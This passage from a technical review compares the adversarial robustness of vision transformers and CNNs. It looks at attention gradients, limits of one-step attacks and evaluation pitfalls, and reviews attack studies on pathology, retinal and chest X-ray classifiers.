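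| Model | Type | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 25.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 | 18.7 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 | 17.4 |

Only ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L can be compared fairly. They have nearly the same number of weights, and both trained for 300 passes with the same type of optimiser and strong augmentation. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 photographs out of 1,000. That lead might be due to chance, depending on how many photographs only one of the two models got right, which the table doesn't show.

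The models in the other pairs differ in more than architecture. ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-101 by 7.5 points, but it has almost twice as many weights and was trained for longer with stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-L beats ViT-B/16 by 10.4 points under a similar recipe, but it is more than twice the size. Depending on the pair chosen, one could use the same four models to argue that either transformers or CNNs perform better.

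Training alone can change one architecture's accuracy under attack by about as much as the full spread in the table. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 28.81% for a ViT-B under AutoAttack at 4/255 after ten passes of ordinary adversarial training, and 34.62% after changes to the training procedure. The ViT-B/16 in the table scored 49.7%, though on different test photographs. That range of about 21 points is similar to the 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and Swin-L. Swin-B results also varied, from 38.61% in the same 2022 study to 47.42% for another group's model, as quoted in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022).

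Small changes to the architecture also affect robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared ViTs with ConvNeXts and found that replacing the step that cuts the image into separate patches with a few convolutional layers significantly increased robustness. In Shao and colleagues' tests of models without adversarial training, putting convolutional layers in front of a ViT lowered robustness instead, and ViT-B/16 fell from 39.8% to 27.7% at 0.001. A ViT with a convolutional front end is also partly a CNN, so the distinction between transformers and CNNs is not sharp.

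Public leaderboards don't settle whether transformers or CNNs are more robust. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, which scores adversarially trained models with AutoAttack. As of July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top entry was built on Swin-L and kept 62.12% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top entry was a WideResNet, a CNN with unusually wide layers, at 75.28%. Another WideResNet led on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. A leaderboard ranks the best submissions, so it also reflects which architectures people chose to devote computing time to.

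### How strong is the case for transformers?

The best evidence for a transformer advantage comes from attacks with very small budgets on models without adversarial training. Under these attacks, ViTs were more accurate than CNNs in Shao and colleagues' tests and, by a smaller margin, in Bai and colleagues' matched test. To explain the advantage, Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations into broad patterns and fine detail and applied each part separately. With an ε of 0.01, the broad patterns left ViT-B/16 with 55.8% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant with 59.0%. The fine detail left them with 33.4% and 3.3%. The ViT seems to rely less on fine detail, and the fine-detail part of the perturbation did most of the damage to the CNN.

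Liu and colleagues also argue that adversarial training works much better on transformers. They tested 55 models and attribute Swin's lead to its layered design together with self-attention. But ConvNeXt-L, which has no self-attention, comes within 2.2 points of Swin-L. Swin was also among the weakest models before adversarial training and the strongest after it, which is further evidence against attributing robustness simply to attention. It also suggests that how models rank without adversarial training is a poor guide to how they rank with it.

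Even Shao and colleagues found no lead for transformers in robust accuracy once they used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their ViT had 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.3% for a WideResNet. The ViT's clean accuracy was higher, at 85.0% against 81.6%. They trained each model for only 20 passes and suspected that the ViT needed more data or more time.

Model size is another confounder. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on altered pictures, such as photographs with geometric masks or changed styles. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an attack success rate about 13 points lower, and a tenfold increase in training data with a rate about 3 points lower. On that trend, ViT-B's larger size alone would make its rate about 7 points lower than ResNet-50's.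 That figure doesn't apply to FGSM, because these attacks used no gradients and had no limit on the size of the change, but it does show why a small CNN is a poor comparison for a large transformer.

Two recent papers lean toward the same conclusion but add no new matched test. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, concludes from the DeiT-S and ResNet-50 experiment that early claims for ViTs often rested on unfair comparisons. It also describes a weakness specific to ViTs, which lose more accuracy than ResNets when someone shifts the phase of an image (the positions of the waves that make it up). *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the comparisons are largely empirical and don't explain what attention contributes during adversarial training. Without that explanation, there is little basis for predicting which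 architecture would be more robust on a new kind of data.

Transformers have a stronger claim to robustness when no attacker is involved. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on pictures with ordinary faults such as blur and noise, and in further tests they traced most of the advantage to the architecture. A hospital may care about this more than about FGSM, since poor scans are common. But newer CNNs caught up here too. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ordinary faults and unfamiliar pictures, ConvNeXt-L with large-scale pretraining averaged 57.4%, the same as the best transformer.

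The results on everyday photographs give little reason to think that self-attention itself protects a model from small worst-case changes. Most of the differences that the fairer comparisons can explain come from training and model size. Some transformers may still have a small advantage, which would be consistent with the 2.2-point difference between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

### What photographs cannot show about medical data

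The collapse in the accuracy of undefended models is the result most likely to carry over to medical images. The attacks do not depend on the subject of the picture, and a diagnostic model trained in the ordinary way resembles the models whose accuracy fell to zero. The perturbation budget at which accuracy collapses and the ranking of architectures are less likely to carry over.

The more robust architecture differs between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though both are collections of everyday photographs, so there is no good reason to expect either ranking to hold for retinal scans or chest X-rays. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ranking also changed with the pretraining dataset. None of these experiments covers a model that a developer trains on photographs and then adapts to a few thousand scans.

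Diagnosis also differs from ImageNet classification as a task. An attack on an ImageNet model succeeds if it changes a dog's breed to any of the 999 other labels, many of them nearly right. A model that decides whether a scan shows disease has only one wrong answer for each case. Missing a tumour does more harm than raising a false alarm, but accuracy on photographs counts every mistake equally. Fine detail may also matter more in medicine. If the small lead of ViTs comes from ignoring fine detail, they could lose it on diagnoses that depend on tiny spots or thin vessels, which any accurate model would have to use.

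For clinical notes and patient records, these experiments offer even less. They include no recurrent networks, and their budgets are for pixels, not words.

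## Why a one-step attack can misjudge a transformer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a case where ResNets were more robust than ViTs under FGSM but less robust under PGD. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can misjudge any model whose gradient changes a lot nearby. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this might happen with transformers, some of which would make a ViT look safer than it is, and at least one of which would make it look worse than an equally robust CNN.

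### Two routes through an attention layer

To get from the loss back to the pixels, backpropagation has to pass through every attention layer. Each layer turns every piece of the input into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score how similar piece A is to piece B, it multiplies A's query and B's key entry by entry and adds up the products. The layer then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

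Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the pieces, and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

A pixel can affect the output by changing the values or by changing the weights, and the gradient adds the two effects together:

change in output = weights × change in values + change in weights × values

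Softmax can make the second term very small. With only two pieces, whose weights are a and 1 − a, the derivative of a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when both weights are 0.5, and about 25 times smaller (0.0099) when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

Suppose the two values are +1 and −1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the output is 0.98, and the first score is 4.6 higher than the second. The gradient implies that raising the second score by 4.6 should lower the output by about 0.09. Raising it by that much actually makes the weights equal and lowers the output to zero, a drop more than ten times as large as the estimate.

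FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not by itself weaken the attack. FGSM can go wrong when the two terms have opposite signs. If raising a pixel adds 20 units to the loss through the values and subtracts 1 unit through the weights, FGSM raises the pixel. That may be the wrong choice if a slightly larger change would have shifted the weights a lot.

Rounding can also remove part of the gradient. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that the softmax in every attention block exposes ViTs to underflow, where a number is so small that the computer stores it as zero. They say this can mask gradients and weaken PGD and other well-known attacks. The problem isn't unique to transformers, since *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that rounding also produced zero gradients in two very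 confident CNNs trained on voting data.

### An attack aimed at the attention weights

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured the two terms in the first six layers of several ViTs, using one randomly chosen photograph. The term for the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values, so an ordinary gradient attack on these models treats the weights almost as constants.

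The attention weights would still be a good target. In a simplified setting, Lovisotto and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls one piece of the input can draw nearly all the attention to it, and that this takes a smaller change when the matrices that produce the queries and keys are large. Training makes them large; in the first layer of ViT-B, the combined matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.80 at random initialisation and 60.96 after training.

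They then attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing a 16-by-16-pixel square in the top left corner, with no limit on the new pixel values. The ordinary version used 250 steps of PGD on the usual loss. The other version added a term that rewards a high similarity score between the attacked square and the class token, an extra vector that a ViT uses to produce its final answer. This term uses the scores before softmax, so softmax can't shrink its gradient in that layer. They ran both versions with and without momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

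| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | PGD with attention term (%) | PGD with momentum (%) | PGD with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | not applicable | 49.0 | not applicable |

For the ViT-B with larger images, ordinary PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 18 points. For DeiT-B, the attention term alone changed the result by only 2 points, while momentum changed it by 19. Much of that model's apparent robustness therefore came from a poor search and had little to do with attention. The ResNet's lead may also depend on where the patch is placed, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could hurt a CNN more.

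The effect was largest on one version of DETR, a model that combines a CNN with a transformer to locate objects in an image. Its average precision, which measures how well it finds objects, fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under the ordinary attack and to 2.1 when the attack included an attention term, even though the patch covered less than 1% of the image.

The attacks in the table are patch attacks with hundreds of steps. FGSM uses the same kind of gradient, so it should also make too little use of the attention weights, but we can't tell from the table how many points of accuracy that accounts for when every pixel changes by a few grey levels.

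### When the straight line misses

FGSM moves an image in a straight line, which works best if the model's output also moves in a straight line. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) tested whether the output does so by moving ImageNet photographs along the FGSM direction in 50 equal steps and tracking the output of the second-to-last layer. In two CNNs, the output moved almost straight. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the output for some photographs turned sharply during the first few steps, then straightened out.

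Changing the transformers' answers also took a larger step along the FGSM direction than changing the CNNs' answers. This was odd because the transformers were less confident, and low confidence usually means that a small step can change the answer. To look for a smaller step, the researchers added random noise to each image and computed the FGSM direction from the noisy image. A much smaller step then made Swin-T give a wrong answer.

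However, the noise was large, at about 0.05 per input value. Kim, Park and colleagues used budgets of 0.001 and 0.002 when they ran a ten-step version of FGSM, and an attacker limited to those budgets could not have added noise that large. The ten-step attack also failed more often on images in the curved regions than on others. Curvature can therefore make FGSM miss a change that would produce a wrong answer, but it may also give some real protection against very small changes.

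Shao and colleagues, who found ViTs more robust than CNNs, tested whether their attacks had failed to find the most damaging changes to the images. They plotted the loss against the number of PGD steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet18. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value, so they concluded that poor optimisation of the attack does not explain the model's robustness.

This is a good answer to the objection that PGD needed more steps, but a weaker one to Lovisotto and colleagues, who improved the attack by changing the objective it maximises while keeping the number of steps the same. The loss can level off during a search even when a higher loss exists at a point the search never reaches. The results of Shao and colleagues show a sign of this. At a budget of 0.003, ViT-S/16 kept 24.6% accuracy under 40-step PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack.

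PGD also made CNNs look more robust than they were. At a budget of 0.001, ConvNeXt-S kept 42.4% accuracy under PGD but 15.9% under AutoAttack, a larger gap than ViT-S/16 showed. The ViTs still led at this budget under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, so failed optimisation probably doesn't explain their whole lead.

### The patch layer may help FGSM

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest a reason why FGSM might be unusually effective against ViTs. A ViT with 16-pixel patches multiplies the 768 numbers in each colour patch (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours) by one large matrix to get the patch's vector. This step is linear, so a single gradient step can change all 768 numbers together to push the vector in a harmful direction. The first filters of a CNN each cover a much smaller area. PGD takes several steps, so it can build up a coordinated pattern against either kind of model,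 and the ViT's disadvantage disappears.

They call this explanation likely and support it with pictures of PGD perturbations. The patterns for ViTs line up with the patch borders, while those for ResNets look more scattered. This difference fits the explanation, but a direct test would change only the patch layer and run FGSM again.

Shao and colleagues provide a rough version of that test with T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of the image before its main transformer layers. They report that the merging step made ViTs more robust to FGSM, as the patch explanation would predict. But under AutoAttack at 0.001, T2T-ViT-14 kept 12.9% accuracy, while ViT-S/16 kept 48.1%. Someone who used FGSM results to choose between these designs could therefore have picked the one less robust to AutoAttack. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the merging step may not fully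 explain the gap.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Attacks on pixels mostly add high-frequency noise, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. If CNNs rely on high-frequency detail more than ViTs do, FGSM and PGD happen to test CNNs where they are weakest. In the filtering experiment by Shao and colleagues, the high-frequency part of a perturbation did far more damage to a ResNet than to a ViT, which supports this idea.

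Their results for hybrid models also support this. With ResNet layers in front, ViT-B/16 kept 7.3% accuracy under the fine part of the perturbation, compared with 33.4% without them. Under the broad part, it kept 79.0% with the ResNet layers and 55.8% without them. The convolutional layers seem to have made the model depend more on edges and lines, which small changes to pixels can easily disturb.

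However, Shao and colleagues filtered an ordinary perturbation after computing it, so they never searched for the most harmful broad pattern. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) came closer to such a search in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. Their attack could change an image's pixels, or it could change the phase or magnitude (strength) of the waves that make up the image. To compare attacks fairly, they measured how much each one degraded the image.

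The ResNets were most vulnerable to changes in pixels, while the ViTs and Swin-B were most vulnerable to changes in phase, which distorted mainly broad patterns. Phase and magnitude attacks strong enough to succeed most of the time worked better on transformers than on ResNets, but the difference mostly disappeared with very faint distortions. ViTs seem to depend less on fine detail, but this protects them mainly from the kind of change FGSM makes.

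Training also affects which kind of change a model is most vulnerable to. A DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a CNN was most vulnerable to changes in pixels, as the ResNets were. Without that imitation, DeiT-S was more vulnerable to changes in phase.

### Very large activations

A more recent explanation applies to CNNs as well as transformers and involves massive activations. These are a few values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found them in ViTs, language models and ResNet18. In all of these, massive activations emerged during training together with robustness to AutoAttack.

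Their theorem concerns the borders between the regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear. A very large entry in the internal vector pushes the vector far from these borders. For any distance δ, a large enough entry guarantees that no change to the input shorter than δ crosses a border.

The proof covers a fully connected ReLU network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It leaves out attention and normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between layers), which real transformers use. It also assumes that the same entry dominates in every layer and that every unit gives this entry enough weight. The required size can grow quickly with depth. Even if no layer's weights can lengthen a vector, the part of the requirement that depends on δ doubles with each layer, so it is 2,048 times as large in the twelfth layer as in the first.

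A model's scores can change steeply within a linear region, so a changed input can get a wrong answer without leaving the region. For a yes-or-no question, FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows if all the allowed changes stay inside one region. So if massive activations work as the theorem describes, they should make FGSM a more accurate test, whether or not the model is robust.

To test whether the largest activations matter, Fahradyan and colleagues set them to zero. They measured consistency, the share of answers, right or wrong, that an attack leaves unchanged. In ViT Tiny, a small ViT, removing the top four activations lowered consistency from 39.84% to 21.88%, while removing four random activations lowered it only to 38.75%. In a small GPT language model, removing the top four lowered it from 59.38% to 1.95%. However, the attack on the GPT model changed the vectors that represent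 the text, which someone editing a document can't do directly.

The large activations clearly matter to these models, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect on robustness from their effect on accuracy in general. Removing them also lowered ViT Tiny's clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, and a damaged model may change its answers more easily under any disturbance. The random activations are a weak control because removing them did almost no damage. A better control would lower clean accuracy by the same amount in some other way.

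### Two theorems about training

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that standard training can leave a transformer short of the best possible robustness even with unlimited data. The model in the proof learns in context, meaning it receives labelled examples and a new case, then predicts the new case's label without changing its weights. The examples fall into two classes, which form bell-shaped clouds with opposite centres. Tasks differ only in how the clouds are rotated.

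Suppose two features have the same average in a class, but one has a variance of 0.01 and the other 1. The most accurate rule divides each average by its variance, so the steadier feature gets 100 times the weight, and an attacker can do great damage by shifting that feature alone. The most robust rule first adds a constant to both variances, and the constant grows with the attacker's budget. If the constant is 1, the steadier feature gets only about twice the weight, so the model depends on it less.

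Standard training leads to the first rule and adversarial training to the second. As the numbers of training tasks and labelled examples grow, the adversarially trained model's error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. With standard training, a fixed gap remains unless all the informative features have the same variance, in which case the two rules weigh the features in the same proportions.

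The theorems assume linear attention, which has no softmax, so they can't show whether saturated attention misleads an attack. They also assume that the model has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative features, and that training finds the best possible weights. The attacker may change only the new case, and the limit applies to the total length of the change, whereas FGSM limits the change to each value separately.

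Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on photographs from categories absent from their training data. On one collection, Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The direction of the theorem's result therefore seems to hold beyond its assumptions, though these models are still small.

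*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* keeps the softmax but reduces the ViT to one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In its artificial pictures, one patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. With a small attack budget, adversarial training goes much like standard training. With a moderate budget, the attention layer barely learns and its weights stay nearly equal, which turns the ViT into a linear model. It can still classify attacked pictures well if the signal is strong enough compared with both the noise and the budget.

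If large ViTs behaved like this simplified one, adversarial training would make them closer to linear, and FGSM would estimate their robustness more accurately than before training because it is exact for linear models. But the proof requires the number of values in each patch to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. With 5,000 scans, that square is 25 million, while a 16-by-16-pixel colour patch has only 768 values.

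### What developers still have to measure

None of these theorems covers a clinical model such as a 12-layer ViT with softmax attention and normalisation, pretrained on photographs and then adapted to a few thousand scans. Mathematically, its gradient still has two terms at every attention layer, and a saturated softmax shrinks one of them. How often its attention saturates, and how much FGSM then overestimates its robustness, depend on the trained model and the scans. Existing studies may not help much, since *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that most work on adversarial robustness still concentrates on CNNs.

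A developer can check for these problems by measuring the share of pixels whose gradient is exactly zero and the model's accuracy under FGSM started from a random point inside the budget. The developer can then run AutoAttack and an attack with an attention term at the same budget. If the model classifies far fewer scans correctly under either attack than under FGSM, the FGSM result was too optimistic. If all the attacks give similar accuracy, the estimate is more believable, but it is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

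## Attacks on medical image classifiers

On photographs, ViTs were more robust than CNNs mainly when the perturbations were very small and the models had no adversarial training. The most detailed comparison on medical images found that ViTs had a similar advantage on slides of cancer tissue.

### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer. The training slides came from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and the test slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. A digitised slide is too large for a model to process whole, so they cut each one into square tiles, gave 100 random tiles the slide's label, and averaged the model's scores over them.

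The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and anything below 0.5 is worse than chance. The researchers pooled the yes-or-no questions for all three subtypes.

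The table shows the patient-level AUROC under PGD and the share of 450 tiles on which FGSM changed the model's answer. BiT is a ResNet with more weights and more pretraining.

| Budget (ε) | ResNet AUROC, PGD | ViT AUROC, PGD | ResNet tiles changed, FGSM (%) | BiT tiles changed, FGSM (%) | ViT tiles changed, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | – | – | – |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 13.3 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
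| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | not given | not given | 64.2 | 62.0 | 55.1 |

At an attack budget of 0.0015, the ResNet did worse than chance, while the ViT remained useful. On a second task, distinguishing two subtypes of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.380 at the smallest budget and to 0.000 at 0.0015, meaning it ranked the cases exactly backwards. The ViT's AUROC was slightly lower before the attack, at 0.768, but it again held up much better.

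At a perturbation size of 0.0015, PGD changed 50.2% of the ResNet's answers and 14.4% of the ViT's, only a few percentage points more than FGSM did, probably because the loss rises almost linearly over such a short distance. Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the ViT's greater robustness, because the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, changed 3.1% of the ViT's answers and 24.0% of the ResNet's. BiT's results also make it harder to attribute the difference to model size or extra pretraining.

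The abstract overstates the results when it calls ViTs "orders of magnitude more robust". At budgets up to 0.0015, the attacks that add noise succeeded between about 3.5 and 10 times as often against the ResNet as against the ViT. The gap was much smaller under AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from the picture, which succeeded 56% to 69% of the time against the ResNet and 45% to 62% against the ViT.

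At a budget of 0.1, the lead nearly disappeared. Square Attack and AutoAttack had identical success rates of 54.9% on the ResNet, 58.0% on BiT and 55.8% on the ViT. The two attacks work very differently, so their rates probably match because both reached the highest rate possible. Standard versions of both skip any image the model already gets wrong, so they can't succeed on more images than the model had classified correctly. If this explanation is right, the models had classified only 55% to 58% of single tiles correctly before the attacks, and by 0.1 both attacks had changed all of those answers. Such low accuracy is plausible, since many tiles from a cancer slide may show little of the cancer.

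Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider attacks of this size less relevant because a person could see them. They base this on a blinded test in which one doctor judged whether noise was visible in three tiles, each attacked with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. The estimated visibility threshold was 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the ViT. By this measure, the doctor would usually have missed an attack of strength 0.1, which defeated the ViT about as often as the CNNs. One observer and three tiles are too few to establish the threshold, but the test gives no reason to ignore strengths between 0.0015 and 0.1.

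If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level, and saving the attacked tile as an 8-bit image would round it away. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend that pathology products use ViTs instead of CNNs for their "inherent protection". Their data support that protection against an attacker who changes each pixel by less than half a grey level, but show very little of it at 25 grey levels. They did not test the range of interest for a real attacker, from one grey level to about eight.

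### One ViT, two kinds of scan

Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, tested a ViT in that range. They adapted one copy of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet to detect tuberculosis, using 7,000 chest X-rays, and another to detect diabetic retinopathy, using 3,662 retinal photographs. Accuracy on unattacked images was 96.4% for the X-rays and 97.6% for the retinal photographs.

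FGSM with an ε of 0.03, about eight grey levels, reduced the retina model's accuracy to 16.5%. The self-adjusting version of PGD reduced it to 0.0% with an ε of 0.003, a tenth of that budget and less than one grey level. In a two-answer task, 0% means that the attack reversed every correct answer. A ViT on medical images can therefore lose all its accuracy at only twice the largest budget at which the pathology ViT still had an AUROC of 0.827. The two results use different measures and different images, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the pathology result holds for other scans.

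The loss of accuracy also depended on the dataset. Almalik and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change that is small in total instead of limiting the change to each pixel, with the same settings on both models. Accuracy fell by 49 points to 47.8% on the X-rays and by 89 points to 9.0% on the retinal images. The models had the same architecture and pretraining and almost the same clean accuracy, but the images, the disease and the number of training examples differed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

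Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested much smaller models on more kinds of image. They trained four designs, each with fewer than a million weights, on seven datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Each model was trained on only 50 images per category. Three of the designs were transformers, including the researchers' own ZACH-ViT, which does not use the position of each image patch. The fourth, ABMIL, takes a weighted average of features from different parts of the image. The attack budgets were 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

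All four models lost most of their performance. Averaged over the perturbation budgets, ZACH-ViT kept 23% of its clean score under FGSM and 18% under a ten-step PGD, while ABMIL kept 31% and 30%. But when Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, ZACH-ViT came first under FGSM and ABMIL came last, although ABMIL came first under PGD.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw the same reversal between one-step and multi-step attacks on photographs. Even under FGSM alone, the ranking depends on how performance is summarised. ABMIL had lower clean scores on most datasets, so it could lose a smaller share of its performance and still score lower under attack. The study did not include a conventional CNN, and its differences are often small. Still, it suggests that a medical paper that reports only FGSM ranks, or only the share of performance kept, could rank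 either kind of model first.

### Models that were wrong before the attack

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Curl and colleagues, appears to contradict the pathology result. It reports that white-box attacks on transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every dataset, while success against CNNs ranged from 79.6% on chest X-rays to 99.5% on skin lesions. Curl and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16, DeiT, Swin and four CNNs with seven methods, at five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, on images of tissue, skin, retinas and chests. FGSM was the weakest method, with an average success rate of 91.5%.

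Curl and colleagues kept the ImageNet weights in all seven models and did not adapt them to the medical tasks, which they say isolates the effect of architecture. But a model trained only on everyday images can't grade retinal images. If the models kept their original output layer, with its 1,000 ImageNet categories, nearly every answer was wrong before any attack. If they got a new, untrained output layer, their answers would have been about as accurate as guesses. A guess is wrong 80% of the time with the five retina categories, 86% with the seven skin categories and 89% with the nine tissue categories.

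The study defines the success rate as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, including any it already misclassified before. The study does not report accuracy on unperturbed inputs, so readers cannot subtract those earlier errors.

The small effect of the perturbation budget supports the same conclusion. Between 2/255 and 32/255, white-box success against CNNs stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. This is ambiguous on its own, since undefended models often fail completely at 4/255, and a rate near its maximum can't rise much. The transfer attacks are stronger evidence, because an attack computed on one model usually needs a fairly large perturbation to fool another. A sixteenfold increase in the budget should therefore help a lot, but success rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% against CNNs and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% against transformers. Six quite different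 attack methods also had nearly the same success rate, from 80.5% to 81.4%. The simplest explanation is that most of these images would have counted as successes without an attack.

Some of the effect is probably real, because white-box success against CNNs was at least 14 points higher than transfer success at every budget. Running the same code with ε set to zero could show within minutes how much is real.

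Curl and colleagues draw two conclusions that depend on this missing figure. The first is that the success rate has almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the perturbation, which they take to be a basic property of adversarial attacks. But if most answers are wrong whatever the perturbation, the correlation will be near zero for any attack. The second is that someone with access to one ViT can fool other ViTs over 91% of the time, but a model that was already wrong would count as fooled even if the attack didn't transfer. Their advice to report more than the success rate is sound, and their own results show why. Those results can't show that transformers are weaker than CNNs on medical images.

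### Near-identical images with different representations

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to classify the image. If a model has learned something like a clinical concept, two scans that look the same to a doctor should have similar representations. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) directly tried to make images that look the same have different representations.

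They started with one retinal photograph and chose a target photograph with a different diagnosis. Their procedure then minimised

½‖f(x̃) − f(x_target)‖²

where f gives the representation and x̃ is the altered copy of the first photograph. Apart from this goal, the procedure is close to PGD. It ran for between roughly 1,500 and 8,000 steps, depending on the step size.

In the attack on MIL-VT, a transformer designed for retinal images, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but their representations had moved most of the way to the target. On one dataset, the average cosine similarity (1 when two representations point in the same direction) was 0.84 with the target and 0.34 with the original. With an ε of 0.02, the model's accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. On a second dataset, where it only had to separate healthy retinas from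 diseased ones, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 27%.

Raising ε to 0.10 made almost no difference. The flat curve is expected here, because the procedure stops gaining once it has matched the target. The classifier sometimes mislabels the matched representation, so some of the surviving accuracy reflects those errors rather than resistance to the attack. An attack that aimed for any wrong answer could well have lowered accuracy further.

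Almalik and colleagues found that the tiny pixel changes made by an attack grow as they pass through a ViT. The model's representations of attacked and clean images were close in the first layers and moved further apart towards the last ones.

The evidence from Shams and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that ViT representations are not semantically meaningful. They also report that the altered images were much more sensitive to random noise than the originals, and they propose using this difference to detect tampering. If an original keeps its label under random noise, the model must give many nearly identical images the same label, and the images it misclassifies are rare and take a deliberate search to find. Such a model could give sensible results on almost every scan a hospital produces and still be easy to attack.

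The study does not show that this weakness is specific to transformers, because it did not run the same procedure on an ordinary CNN. It tested MIL-VT and MedViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers. The procedure also lowered MedViT's accuracy, by 73 points for blood cells and 23 points for skin lesions. Attackers can reverse a CNN's answers with invisible changes to an image, so its late representations presumably shift too.

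### Why chest X-ray results differ so much

Most of the medical FGSM results concern CNNs on chest X-rays, and they range from a mild loss in performance to near-total failure. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, compared their results with those of earlier groups. Pal and colleagues (2021), Kansal and colleagues (2022), Gougeh (2021), and Tripathi and Mishra (2020) all attacked models that detect COVID-19. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten attacks on two CNNs, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The figures below are as quoted by Ashraf and colleagues.

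| Study | Task | FGSM result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | disease or no disease | drop of 13 to 24 points |
| Kansal and colleagues | COVID-19 | drop of up to 23 points |
| Gougeh | COVID-19 | average drop of 41.1 points |
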